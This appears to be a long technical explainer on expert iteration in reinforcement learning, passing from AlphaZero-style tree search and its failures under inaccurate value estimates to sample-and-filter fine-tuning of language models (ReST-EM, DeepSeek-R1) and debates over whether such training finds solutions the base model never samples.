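If the third move in the earlier example is really a blunder with a value of 0.1, but the search still gives it 0.9, y stays the same. The expected result still rises from 0.47 to 0.73 according to the search's values, but the true expected result falls from 0.39 to 0.22. The apprentice learns to play the blunder 64 per cent of the time instead of 10 per cent. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) makes the general point that a policy that is better according to approximate search values may not be better in the real game.

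The values don't have to be very accurate, however, as long as they rank the moves better than the prior does. In this example, the new policy is an improvement if the third move's true value is above 0.42, less than half of the search's estimate.

An error in the other direction does less damage at first. If the third move is worth 0.9 and the search gives it 0.2, its probability drops from 0.10 to 0.05 and the expected result falls from 0.47 to 0.46. But this error may last longer, because the program rarely plays a move it underrates and so collects little data to correct its value network. It will play a move it overrates, and the resulting losses in self-play provide that data.

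Value networks seem to be least reliable on moves the policy rarely plays. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) took trained MuZero agents and replaced their tree search with breadth-first search, which ignores the prior, tries every move and picks the one with the highest value. Performance collapsed. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, trying each of the five moves once and picking the one with the highest value was substantially worse than using the policy without search. The collapse also occurred when the search used the real game instead of MuZero's learned model, so the cause was the value network. The prior therefore saves computation and also keeps the search among positions that the value network can evaluate reliably.

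A more direct remedy is to give uncertain values less weight. In *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, Oren and colleagues multiply each move's advantage (its estimated value minus the policy's average) by τ²/(τ² + σ²). σ² is the variance of the estimate's error, and τ² describes how much true advantages vary. If the two are equal, the advantage is halved. The weighting improved the overall results of an AlphaZero variant in 9×9 Go and chess. The derivation assumes that errors average out to zero, so the method offers little protection against a value network that is confidently and consistently wrong about some type of position.

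### Trying unlikely moves with few simulations

A search can't benefit from the value of a move it never tries, even if that value is perfectly accurate. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example in which search makes play worse. Three moves have values 0, 0 and 1, and the network gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so its expected result is 0.2. A search with two simulations examines the two most likely moves and plays the better one, so its expected result is 0. AlphaZero's random noise at the root makes the search try other moves, but it doesn't guarantee an improvement either, because it can also disturb a policy that was already optimal.

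Their algorithm, Gumbel AlphaZero, chooses which moves to examine at random, in a way that does carry a guarantee. It has three steps:

1. Draw a random number g(a) for each move from a particular bell-shaped but lopsided distribution, the Gumbel distribution, and add it to log π(a). The move with the highest total is then an exact random sample from π.
2. Examine the n moves with the highest totals. They are n different moves sampled from π.
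3. Play the examined move with the highest g(a) + log π(a) + σ(q(a)), where σ is any function that increases with q.

For any draw of the random numbers, the network alone would have played the move with the highest g(a) + log π(a), and that move is always among the n examined. The third step switches to another move only if that move's q is higher, because the original already has the highest sum of the other two terms. The final choice is therefore at least as good as the network's on every draw, and so also on average. Both steps must use the same random numbers. In the counterexample, two simulations include the third move 49 per cent of the time, so the expected result lies between 0.20 and 0.49, depending on how much weight σ gives to the values.

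The guarantee assumes correct values. When the values are noisy, the algorithm divides its simulations among the candidate moves by sequential halving. It visits all the candidates equally often, drops the worse half and repeats with the rest. With 200 simulations and 16 candidates, this takes four stages of about 50 simulations each. Each remaining move gets about 3 visits in the first stage, then 6, 12 and 25 in the later ones.

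Danihelka and colleagues also changed the training target. A visit-count target gives every untried move a probability of zero. They instead assume that an untried move has the policy's average value, and then set the target policy proportional to π(a) exp(σ(q(a))). Suppose the search in the three-move example has tried only the first two moves, with values 0.4 and 0.5. With σ(q) = 5q and an average value of 0.47, the target probabilities are 0.60, 0.28 and 0.12. The expected result still rises slightly, to 0.49, and a later search can still find the strong third move.

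In 9×9 Go, ordinary MuZero failed to learn when it trained with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while Gumbel MuZero learned reliably with two. With 400 simulations per move, Gumbel MuZero matched or outperformed ordinary MuZero in full-size Go and chess. Its advantage is limited to searches with few simulations relative to the number of legal moves.

### Whether the search needs a tree

The tree stores separate statistics for every position it contains, which is useful only if simulations return to the same positions. To test whether something else could do this job, Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Gradient Search*, compared three searches in Hex. All of them use the AlphaZero formula for the first move of each simulation and differ in how they choose the moves after it:

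- *Monte Carlo search* samples them from the network's policy, which stays fixed.
- *Policy Gradient Search* samples them from a copy of the network's policy. After each simulation, a policy gradient update makes the moves in it more or less probable according to the value of the position it reached. To save computation, only the final part of the network changes.
- *MCTS* uses the statistics stored in its tree.

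They played the searches against each other on a 9×9 board with 800 simulations per move, using networks from three stages of one training run. The ratings are relative to the same network without search, with a margin of error of about 30:

| Stage of training | Monte Carlo search | Policy Gradient Search | MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early (epoch 10) | 335 | 466 | 481 |
| Middle (epoch 230) | 153 | 198 | 244 |
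| End (epoch 450) | 125 | 166 | 171 |

Even the fixed policy gains a lot from search. Across all the networks tested, adapting the later moves without a tree added about 65 Elo on average, and adding the tree gained only about 20 more. So most of the benefit of MCTS over the simplest search seems to come from learning during the search, and the tree is one way to store what the search has learned.

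Small differences matter more when the search serves as the expert, because each round builds on the one before. In full training runs, MCTS produced clearly the strongest networks, followed by Policy Gradient Search and then Monte Carlo search. Policy Gradient Search's learning rate was poorly chosen, which made the comparison somewhat unfair to it. The final program trained with Policy Gradient Search still beat MoHex 2.0, the strongest open-source Hex program, by 375 games to 273, while the one trained with Monte Carlo search lost to MoHex 2.0 by 540 to 108.

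Hamrick and colleagues studied which of MuZero's uses of search matter. MuZero searches to produce training targets, to choose moves during training, and to choose moves in the final evaluation. The researchers switched these uses on and off in eight tasks, including Go, Sokoban, Atari games and simulated robots. The scores below run from 0 for an untrained network to 100 for the full program.

| Where MuZero uses the full search | Median of eight tasks | Ms. Pacman | Sokoban | 9×9 Go |
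|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training targets | 68.5 | 46.0 | 69.4 | 48.8 |
| Moves during training | 66.7 | 57.7 | 0.0 | 34.5 |
| Both | 90.3 | 92.5 | 88.1 | 55.5 |
| Both, and moves in evaluation | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A version that looked only one step ahead to produce its targets and chose its moves without search had a median of 46.7. Search therefore helps training both by providing better targets and by leading the program into more instructive positions. In most tasks, the trained network then needs little search during evaluation. Go is an exception. The full program won 72 per cent of its games against Pachi, a strong amateur-level program, while the network alone won 40 per cent.

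Hamrick and colleagues also limited the depth of the tree during training. Two moves of lookahead gave reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go, although greater depth still helped in Go. After the first move of a simulation, balancing promising moves against neglected ones made no measurable difference except in Go. In Atari, a program may not need a deep search. Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues (2021), in *Muesli*, matched MuZero's results there. Their method also penalises departures from the prior policy and learns a model, but it chooses its moves directly from the network.

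Newer searches keep only some features of MCTS. Frankston and Howard's search still has a tree, but it divides the simulations in advance according to the prior instead of adapting to results. This lets a graphics processor evaluate positions in large batches, and in Connect-4, Othello and Dots-and-Boxes the search trained equally good networks in about a third of the time. Another method follows many lines of play in parallel, copying the promising ones and dropping others. Its basic form breaks down in long searches because all surviving lines eventually begin with the same move. In *Twice-Sequential Monte Carlo for Tree Search*, Oren and colleagues fixed this by passing values back to the root, as MCTS does, and by adding sequential halving. Their version outperformed Gumbel AlphaZero's search across a range of tasks.

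### When the loop stops

If the values in the three-move example never changed and the apprentice copied each new policy perfectly, repeated rounds with λ = 0.2 would give expected results of 0.47, 0.73, 0.85 and 0.88. These results would approach 0.90, the value of the best move. Further progress in that position would require different search values, which can come from a better value network or from better play deeper in the tree.

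An apprentice that matches its expert has nothing more to learn from it, but the loop can continue if the rebuilt expert is stronger, as it was in Hex after the first network had caught up with plain MCTS. The loop stops when the rebuilt expert is no better than the apprentice. If the search has exact values and enough simulations, the policy is then optimal. With approximate values, the search may just be misjudging the better moves or never trying them. The search returns roughly the policy it started from in both cases, so agreement between the network and the search is not evidence of perfect play.

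A network that is too small to reproduce its expert's choices can also stop improving, even though every search still finds better moves.

In the Policy Gradient Search experiment, the lead of MCTS over the network alone fell from 481 Elo early in training to 171 at the end. The lead would be expected to shrink as the network learns more of what the search can find, though the ratings at each stage come from separate tournaments. Anthony and colleagues report that the program was still improving when training ended.

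## Sampling and filtering as the expert in language models

In most language-model versions of expert iteration, a verifier filters the model's own samples and the model is trained to imitate those that pass. This sample-and-filter method has several other names. *Automatic Curriculum Expert Iteration for Reliable LLM Reasoning* (Zhao, Dong et al., 2024) treats "rejection sampling" and "reward-ranked fine-tuning" as synonyms for expert iteration, and *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) calls the underlying operation success conditioning.

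### The loop

```
1  model₀ = a language model that solves some of the training problems
2  for i = 1, 2, 3, …
3      samples = K answers from modelᵢ₋₁ to every training problem
4      data    = the samples that the verifier accepts
5      data    = data without duplicates, or with a limit per problem
6      modelᵢ  = the pretrained model, fine-tuned on data
7      stop when accuracy on held-out problems no longer rises
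```

Lines 3 to 5 are the expert. Line 6 is imitation learning again. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, here with the loss −log π(y|x) on each accepted answer y.

The samples in line 3 have to differ, or K answers are no more useful than one. Temperature is the main control over how much they vary. At temperature 1, a program samples tokens with the model's own probabilities, and lower temperatures make the likely tokens even more likely. Havrilla and colleagues drew 96 answers per problem at temperature 1. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) drew 32 per mathematics problem and 64 per programming problem at temperature 0.7, choosing each token from the 40 most likely.

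Line 5 keeps easy problems from filling the dataset. Singh and colleagues kept at most ten solutions per problem. Havrilla and colleagues removed duplicates, which can shrink the data a great deal. For one of their models, 96 samples per training problem contained an average of only 2.9 different correct solutions.

### Restarting or continuing

AlphaZero updates one network continuously. Line 6 instead restarts training from the pretrained model in every round, so earlier learning carries over only through the solutions the previous model wrote, which the next model is trained to imitate.

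Havrilla and colleagues found this restart crucial for the best performance. Singh and colleagues compared it with continuing from the last model, using APPS, a set of introductory programming problems. The two choices did about equally well on new APPS problems, but the restarted model was substantially better on HumanEval, a different programming benchmark. This is probably because each round of training on a narrow set of problems weakens the model's general abilities, and restarting keeps these losses from adding up.

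Training that restarts can still use data from earlier rounds. Havrilla and colleagues added each round's solutions to those of earlier rounds, as the online version of expert iteration did in Hex, while Singh and colleagues trained only on the latest batch.

### The policy that the filter defines

Let p be the probability that the model answers problem x correctly. With unlimited samples and no removal of duplicates, the accepted answers follow the distribution

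π\*(y|x) = π(y|x) · 1[y is correct] / p

where 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Dividing by p makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a model gives probability 0.2 to one correct solution, 0.1 to another and 0.7 to wrong answers. Then p is 0.3, and the expert gives the two solutions probabilities 0.67 and 0.33. The first is still twice as likely as the second, because the filter has no preference among correct answers.

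The KL distance from the last section measures how far this expert is from the model. For every accepted answer, the ratio of the new probability to the old is 1/p, so

KL(π\*, π) = Σ π\*(y|x) ln( π\*(y|x) / π(y|x) ) = ln(1/p) = −ln p

For p = 0.3 the distance is 1.2. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) point out in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* that the expert π\* is closer to the model π than any other policy that always answers correctly. This is because, for any such policy q, KL(q, π) = KL(q, π\*) − ln p, and KL(q, π\*) is zero only when q equals π\*.

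Removing duplicate samples changes the target distribution. If both solutions in the example appear among the samples and each counts once, the apprentice learns to write them equally often. Sampling at a low temperature also changes the target, because the filter then selects from a sharpened version of the model's distribution.

The same formula has a version for single steps. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an accepted answer takes action a in state s is

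π\*(a|s) = π(a|s) · Q(s, a) / V(s)

Here Q and V are the chances of success if the model itself writes the rest of the answer. In the problem about eggs, the model might start with "3 × 12 = 36" 40 per cent of the time and then succeed with probability 0.7. The other 60 per cent of the time, it might start with "3 × 12 = 32" and recover with probability 1/30. Its overall success rate would be 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 1/30 = 0.30. Among the accepted answers, 93 per cent would begin with the right product and 7 per cent with the wrong one. Counting the accepted answers is enough to get this result, provided there are many of them, so no program has to estimate Q or V.

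Russo proves that following π\* never lowers the chance of success from any state, and usually raises it. In text generation, the effect of appending a token is deterministic, so a model that followed π\* exactly would reproduce the accepted answers in their correct proportions and never fail on the problem.

### The first step as a policy gradient

Sample-and-filter looks like supervised learning, but its first training step is a policy gradient step. Set the reward R to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and use no baseline. The policy gradient is then E[R ∇ log π(y|x)], which equals ∇p, the direction that raises the success rate fastest. The imitation loss averages −log π(y|x) over accepted answers only. At the start of fine-tuning, while the model is still the one that drew the samples, the direction that reduces this loss is

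E[ R ∇ log π(y|x) ] / p = ∇p / p = ∇ ln p

The two directions are identical, and the second is longer by a factor of 1/p.

After that step, a policy gradient method would draw new answers from the changed model, whereas sample-and-filter keeps training on the old ones. Russo argues that this reuse is legitimate because the old answers, though out of date as samples of the current policy, are still exactly the right samples of π\*, which stays fixed for the whole round. Reuse also saves resources, because producing and checking answers often takes far more resources than additional training on them. In a loop that restarts from the pretrained model, the equality can hold only in the first round, because later rounds begin training from a different model than the one that drew the samples.

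With many problems, the result depends on how the program weights the accepted answers. If it pools them all, a problem with success rate p = 0.3 contributes 30 times as many answers as one with p = 0.01, and the first step raises the average success rate. Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that if the program first averages the accepted answers within each problem, the first step raises roughly the average of ln p. A gain from 0.01 to 0.02 then counts as much as one from 0.3 to 0.6. A limit of ten solutions per problem falls between these two schemes.

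The logarithm is only approximate because a problem without any accepted answers drops out. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works out exactly what K samples achieve: the average over accepted answers raises

pass@1 + pass@2 / 2 + pass@3 / 3 + … + pass@K / K

This sum approaches ln p, up to a constant, as K grows. More samples therefore reduce noise and also give weight to rarer successes. The paper treats the logarithm as the principled goal because ordinary supervised learning maximises the log-probability of the right label. Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer it. A model flexible enough to solve every problem reaches the same optimum with either weighting, but for a model that has to make trade-offs, they expect the best choice to vary by task.

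### Expectation-maximisation

Singh and colleagues derive the loop from expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard statistical method for fitting a model when part of the data is hidden. They named their version ReST-EM, after an earlier method called Reinforced Self-Training. The observed fact is "the answer was correct", and the hidden part is the solution that led to it. EM alternates between two steps:

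- *Expectation.* With the model fixed, find the distribution of the hidden solutions given success. This is π\*, and the program approximates it by sampling and filtering.
- *Maximisation.* With π\* fixed, find the model that fits it best. This is the fine-tuning.

The derivation guarantees that any new model's success rate on a training problem is at least exp(−KL(π\*, π_new)). At p = 0.3, the KL divergence starts at 1.2, so the bound starts at exp(−1.2) = 0.3. If fine-tuning reduces the divergence to 0.5, the new success rate is at least 0.61. Over many problems, the average ln p cannot fall if the new model fits π\* at least as well as the old one did.

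The guarantee applies to the full distribution π\*, but a real round has only a few samples from it. A model can memorise those samples without becoming much more likely to produce other correct solutions. The guarantee also covers only the training problems.

### Three problems and 96 samples

The effect of one round depends heavily on p. Suppose the training set contains three problems and the program draws 96 answers to each.

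| Success rate p | Expected correct answers | Chance of at least one | Distance −ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 28.8 | about 100% | 1.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.96 | 62% | 4.6 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0096 | 1% | 9.2 |

The third column is the pass@96 of each problem, 1 − (1 − p)⁹⁶. According to *ANCORA* (2026), if the program averages the accepted answers within each problem, the expected update is the ideal update multiplied by pass@96. The easy problem gets the full update, the middle one gets 62 per cent of it on average, and the hard one gets almost none.

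Suppose the first two problems each yield at least one correct answer, the third yields none, and the apprentice imitates perfectly. In the next round, the apprentice solves the first two problems every time. The filter then removes nothing, so π\* equals π on these problems and the apprentice learns nothing more from them. If training has not affected the third problem, the apprentice still has about a 1 per cent chance per round of producing a correct answer to it, and the first would take about 105 rounds on average.

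Faster progress has to come from generalisation. Learning to solve the first two problems may teach the model a technique that also helps with the third. If its success rate on the third problem rises from 0.0001 to 0.001, the chance of getting a training example rises to 9 per cent, and at 0.01 it is 62 per cent. Such increases make a second round worth running. The alternative is to draw more samples, but at the original success rate, a 62 per cent chance takes nearly 9,700.

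The training is meant to improve performance on problems outside the training set, so it depends on generalisation as well as imitation. Perfect imitation of the solved problems would be worthless alone, since their answers were already known. The loop also needs a source of correct answers to start. Davis and Recht note that if neither the model nor the engineer can produce them, no fine-tuning algorithm of this type can make progress.

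### Early results on grade-school mathematics

Havrilla and colleagues tested sample-and-filter against PPO in 2024, using Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. They first trained each model on human-written solutions. The results for the smaller model were:

| Training of the 7B model | One greedy answer | Majority of 96 | pass@96 |
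|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions, 2 passes | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| Human solutions, 4 passes | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| Expert iteration, 2 rounds | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| PPO, four variants | 0.43–0.46 | 0.47–0.52 | 0.71–0.79 |

A greedy answer takes the most likely token at every step. Expert iteration started from the model trained for four passes over the human solutions and raised its greedy accuracy by 7 percentage points. The 13B model's accuracy rose from 0.48 to 0.53. In both cases, accuracy stopped improving after two rounds.

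About half of the rise in pass@96 from 0.72 to 0.80 restored coverage that supervised training had taken away. The model had scored 0.76 after two passes over the human solutions, and two more passes raised its greedy accuracy but made its answers less varied, which lowered pass@96 to 0.72. Havrilla and colleagues conclude that the later training mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve with enough attempts.

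They also ran both methods with no human solutions except two worked examples in the first prompt. On GSM8K, the 7B model rose from 0.05 to 0.31 with expert iteration and to 0.32 with PPO. On SVAMP, an easier set of word problems, it rose from 0.06 to 0.58 with expert iteration and to 0.44 with PPO. These runs kept improving for about four rounds. The model had more to learn, probably including the expected form of an answer.

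Expert iteration used about ten times as many samples as PPO in the main experiment, but runs of both methods took about a day because PPO needs more memory and so generates samples more slowly. Much of the sampling was unnecessary. In the GSM8K runs without human solutions, using 4 samples per problem instead of 96 reduced the total to PPO's level and lowered accuracy by only a few percentage points.

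The comparison showed that a simple filter could compete with a full policy gradient method when the verifier was reliable and the starting model could already solve some of the problems. It is now mainly of historical interest, because both Llama models were small and GPT-4 already answered 91 per cent of the GSM8K problems at the time.

### ReST-EM and overfitting

ReST-EM applied the loop to larger models and harder problems. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 models on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a set of competition problems, and on the 2,342 introductory problems of APPS. The largest model's accuracy on test problems rose by 6.3 percentage points on MATH and 6.4 on APPS. With majority voting over 64 samples per question, the fine-tuned model scored 48.8 per cent on MATH, compared with 44.0 per cent for the original.

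Only a few rounds were useful. Accuracy on the training problems rose steadily with each round, but accuracy on the test problems did not keep up. On MATH, most of the gain came in the first round, and on APPS, the second round lowered test accuracy. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, which would be more severe on APPS because it has less than a third as many problems. In the three-problem example, this means that the later rounds mainly repeated problems the model could already solve, and the model learned those problems instead of methods that carry over to new ones.

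Further rounds still helped somewhat on MATH. Drawing three times as many solutions from the original model and training once gave 40.3 per cent, compared with 41.0 per cent after two ordinary rounds and 41.9 per cent after three. The three rounds together used as many samples as the single large one, so the 1.6-point difference roughly measures the benefit of rebuilding the expert between rounds over drawing more samples from the original. The difference is small, and the experiment was run only once.

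Some of the gain comes from the form of the data. The models found at least one correct solution for about 5,000 of the MATH problems. Singh and colleagues trained one model on a human solution to each of these problems and another on a single model-written solution to each, and the second did better. They think a model learns more easily from text similar to its own. This would fit with the small value of −ln p for such text, since the model has less to change.

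A stronger expert helps further. The smaller PaLM 2 model improved more when it imitated the larger model's solutions than when it imitated its own. The larger model had solved more of the problems, which gave the smaller one more examples to learn from. The gains from ReST-EM were largest on problems that the original model solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time, and smaller on problems it solved less often, where accepted answers are scarcer.

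### Current training pipelines

Russo, writing in 2026, describes rejection sampling followed by fine-tuning as a core component of the training that follows pretraining. It now often serves as one stage among several, with a policy gradient method doing most of the work on reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on an open reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives a detailed example. The pipeline has four stages:

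1. Fine-tune the pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning.
2. Train it with GRPO on problems with checkable answers.
3. Sample several answers per problem from the resulting model, keep the correct ones, and fine-tune DeepSeek-V3-Base on them.
4. Train with GRPO again, on a mixture of reasoning problems and general requests.

The third stage is one round of sample-and-filter, including the restart. It produced about 600,000 reasoning examples, and DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other tasks. Besides checking answers, the filter removed reasoning that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. For some problems without a simple automatic check, another language model compared the answer with the reference solution.

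| Model after | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating | Aider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 59.0% | 1,534 | 6.7% |
| Stage 2 | 74.0% | 1,687 | 25.6% |
| Stage 3 | 78.1% | 1,746 | 44.8% |
| Stage 4 | 79.8% | 2,029 | 53.3% |

AIME is a high-school mathematics competition, Codeforces is a programming contest site, and Aider tests code editing. After the restart, supervised training alone brought the pretrained model to the level of the GRPO-trained model that had written the solutions, and slightly above it in mathematics. The table doesn't isolate the filter's contribution, because stage 3 also introduced new data. *DeepSeek-R1* credits the large gain on Aider partly to added software engineering examples. Stage 3 also lowered some scores, including one on a Chinese knowledge test from 91.9 to 86.4 per cent.

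In this pipeline, sample-and-filter transfers what was learned through reinforcement learning into a fresh model, in a readable form and together with other skills. In ReST-EM, by contrast, the loop itself had to produce the improvement. Creating the fine-tuning data took only about 5,000 of the project's 147,000 GPU hours.

Sampling and filtering is useful when checking is slow, because a program can generate and check answers at any time and training can reuse them for many steps. DeepSeek applied little reinforcement learning to software engineering because the tests took too long, and named rejection sampling as one of two possible remedies.

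A filter can also select for something other than correctness. In a variant by Zhao and colleagues, a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores −1, while "I don't know" gets a positive score only after a long attempt. Resampling answers by these scores taught models to decline problems beyond their ability and raised the precision of their answers by 10 to 24 percentage points.

### Compared with tree search

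Both experts turn a policy into training targets for the same policy, but almost every part of the procedure differs.

| Part | Tree search in AlphaZero | Sample-and-filter |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of choice | One move | One whole answer |
| Use of computation | Each simulation depends on the results of earlier ones | All K samples are independent |
| Source of values | A value network, trained on finished games | The verifier, once per answer |
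| Bad results | Reduce a move's share of the visits | Disappear from the data |
| Unlikely options | A bonus and random noise favour some of them | Appear only if the model samples them |
| Training data | Every position, from won and lost games | Only the text of correct answers |
| Target for one step | λπ / (α − q) | πQ / V |

The last row can be compared directly with tree search on the three-move example from the last section. The network gave the moves probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and their chances of winning were 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. Tree search with λ = 0.2 raised the third move's probability to 0.64 and the expected result from 0.47 to 0.73. Conditioning on success changes the probabilities to 0.60, 0.21 and 0.19, which gives an expected result of 0.52. Three more rounds raise the expected result to 0.59, 0.67 and then 0.75, so conditioning takes four rounds to overtake one round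 of search.

Filtering improves the policy slowly here because a bad move still wins 40 per cent of the time, and each of those wins enters the training data. Since Q cannot exceed 1, one round can multiply a move's probability by at most 1/V, or about 2.1 in this position. More samples give a more accurate estimate of the same target but do not raise that limit, whereas more simulations reduce λ and move the target closer to the best move. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, prove that repeated rounds still reach the best policy available. For this example, their bound guarantees an expected result within 0.01 of the optimum after 12 rounds.

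This weakness disappears when a written answer can be checked reliably. Each complete answer is either right or wrong, so Q is 1 or 0, and a single round would remove every error if the apprentice could imitate π\* exactly. The main difficulty is then finding a correct answer rather than weighing the options.

The values used in filtering also have an advantage over those used in tree search, because exact conditioning on success with a perfect verifier cannot make the policy worse, whereas errors in AlphaZero's value network can.

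Sampling and filtering can usually serve as the expert only during training. A Go program can also use its search in a match, since the search needs only the rules and the network. In GSM8K or MATH, the filter needs the known answer, so it can't be used on a new question. Formal proof is an exception, because a proof checker needs no answer key.

MCTS also adapts to its own results as it runs, and this adaptation gave it most of its lead over the simplest search in Hex. In sample-and-filter, the 96th answer comes from the same distribution as the first, even if the first 95 all failed in the same way. Repeating the rounds does not remove this dependence on the starting model. In Brun and Sun's theorem, the best policy is only the best among those restricted to actions that have a positive probability under the initial policy.

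## Solutions the model does not sample

Sample-and-filter trains a model only on answers that the model itself has written. This seems to put a ceiling on the method, and the argument for that ceiling has three premises:

1. The filter chooses among the model's samples and adds nothing to them.
2. If the model almost never writes a certain solution, that solution will not be among the samples.
3. Training on the accepted samples makes those solutions more likely, but no others.

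If all three are true, the loop can make a model more reliable on problems it already sometimes solves, but it cannot find new solutions.

### Ten steps in a row

It is true by construction that the filter only chooses. Its target π\* gives probability zero to every answer that has probability zero under the model. But a language model gives every token some probability, so hardly any text is strictly impossible. (Sampling only from the 40 most likely tokens, as in ReST-EM, does rule some texts out.)

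Whether a rare solution turns up therefore depends on the number of samples. In the earlier three-problem example, the hardest problem had about a 1 per cent chance of a correct answer in 96 samples. With 7,500 problems that hard, the size of the MATH training set, one round of 96 samples per problem would solve about 72 on average. If each sample had only a one in 10 billion chance of being correct, the same round would have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving even one problem.

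A model can easily have almost no chance of sampling a correct long solution, because every step has to be right. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.1, provided the earlier steps are right. It then gets all ten right about once in 10¹⁰ samples. If a program could check each step separately, the model could resample each step until it was right before moving on, which would take about ten tries per step, or 100 in total.

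That calculation assumes a very good step check. It has to recognise steps from which the model can still finish, which is harder than recognising true statements, because a correct line of algebra may lead nowhere. It also has to reject nearly all the bad steps. Suppose it accepts every good step and some share of the bad ones, and the program starts again from the beginning whenever the final answer is wrong:

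| Share of bad steps accepted | Steps sampled per correct solution |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| 1% | about 220 |
| 10% | about 32,000 |
| All (no step check) | 100 billion |

Even a mediocre check greatly reduces the sampling needed, but with a false acceptance rate of 10 per cent, the search still takes over 300 times as much sampling as it would with a perfect check.

### The sharpening analysis

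*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit of this kind for self-training without any outside check. The reward is the model's own probability for a whole answer, so training makes the model's most likely answer even more likely.

Search can improve a model because ordinary generation may miss the most likely answer. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. Ten equally likely continuations follow A, and only one follows B. Greedy generation starts with A and produces a complete answer with probability 0.06, although the answer that starts with B has probability 0.4. A more likely answer may not be more often correct, but in one test on MATH problems, correct answers tended to have higher probabilities than wrong ones.

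If y\*(x) is the most likely answer to problem x, the difficulty of sharpening depends on the coverage coefficient

C = E[ 1 / π(y\*(x)|x) ]

which is the average number of samples it takes to see that answer once. In the worst case, any method that only samples from the original model and reads off probabilities needs a number of samples that grows in proportion to C. Fine-tuning on the most probable of N samples comes close to this limit. With a verifier, the corresponding number for a correct answer is 1/p, or 10¹⁰ in the ten-step example.

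The theorem supports the second premise for methods that sample passively. Huang, Block and colleagues also show that reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can work without good coverage if the models it can choose from have enough structure that results on some answers give information about others.

### How games reach unlikely moves

A winning ten-move plan in Go may also be extremely improbable under the network's policy, but AlphaGo Zero never has to sample the whole plan at once. It searches at every position it reaches, so the first move enters the training data as soon as a search selects it, even if the network cannot yet play the other nine. The value network, though imperfect, takes the place of the step check.

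The exploration bonus and the root noise also lead the search to moves to which the network gives a low probability. If the network gives a move probability 0.001 and the noise puts a fifth of its weight there, the prior becomes 0.75 × 0.001 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.051, about 50 times as high. If the move turns out well, later searches can find it without the noise. The partly random opening moves of each game spread these searches over many positions.

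Language models have fewer opportunities than game-playing agents to discover solutions they do not already sample. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point to two differences. There are far more possible texts than possible games, and language models start from pretraining, whereas AlphaGo Zero started from random play. Pretraining makes the first successes possible, but answers very different from those the pretrained model tends to produce are usually nonsense and earn no reward. Even a random game of Go has a winner, so it always provides a training signal.

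### Base models overtaking trained ones

If training adds new solutions, a trained model should solve problems that its base model, the version before reinforcement learning, cannot solve in any reasonable number of attempts. Yue and colleagues tested this with policy gradient methods, mainly GRPO, so their results apply to sample-and-filter only by analogy. They compared base and trained versions of models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, drawing up to 1,024 samples per problem.

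The trained models were better with one sample, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of samples grew. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 samples. In one run, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
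|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain in single-sample accuracy came early, before most of the loss of coverage. The loss is avoidable. When Yue and colleagues compared six policy gradient methods on this test, pass@256 ranged from 67.0 to 69.7 per cent, and three of the methods matched the base model or scored slightly above it.

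Base models also solved almost every problem that their trained versions solved. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a base model solved 23 at least once and its trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a block of about 50 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained one solved 20, including one that the base model had not solved.

Trained models give less varied answers, which hurts them when they have many attempts. To control for this, Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's temperature until its outputs were as random as the base model's. This improved its coverage slightly, but it stayed below the base model's.

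By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's solutions solved considerably more problems than its base model, however many samples each was given. Imitation can therefore extend the range of problems a model solves if the solutions come from a stronger source.

One objection to these comparisons is that pass@k counts correct answers reached by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniformly random guesses would include the right one 64 per cent of the time. A base model with more varied answers could gain more from such luck.

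Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. On AIME, after they removed questions that were easy to guess, the counts were 5 out of 6 and 4 out of 6. The base models also overtook the trained ones in programming, where a wrong program rarely passes every test by luck. Luck alone therefore does not explain the result. But they checked few problems by hand, and finding one valid solution to a problem doesn't show how large the gap would be if pass@k counted only valid solutions.

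### When easy problems make hard ones likelier

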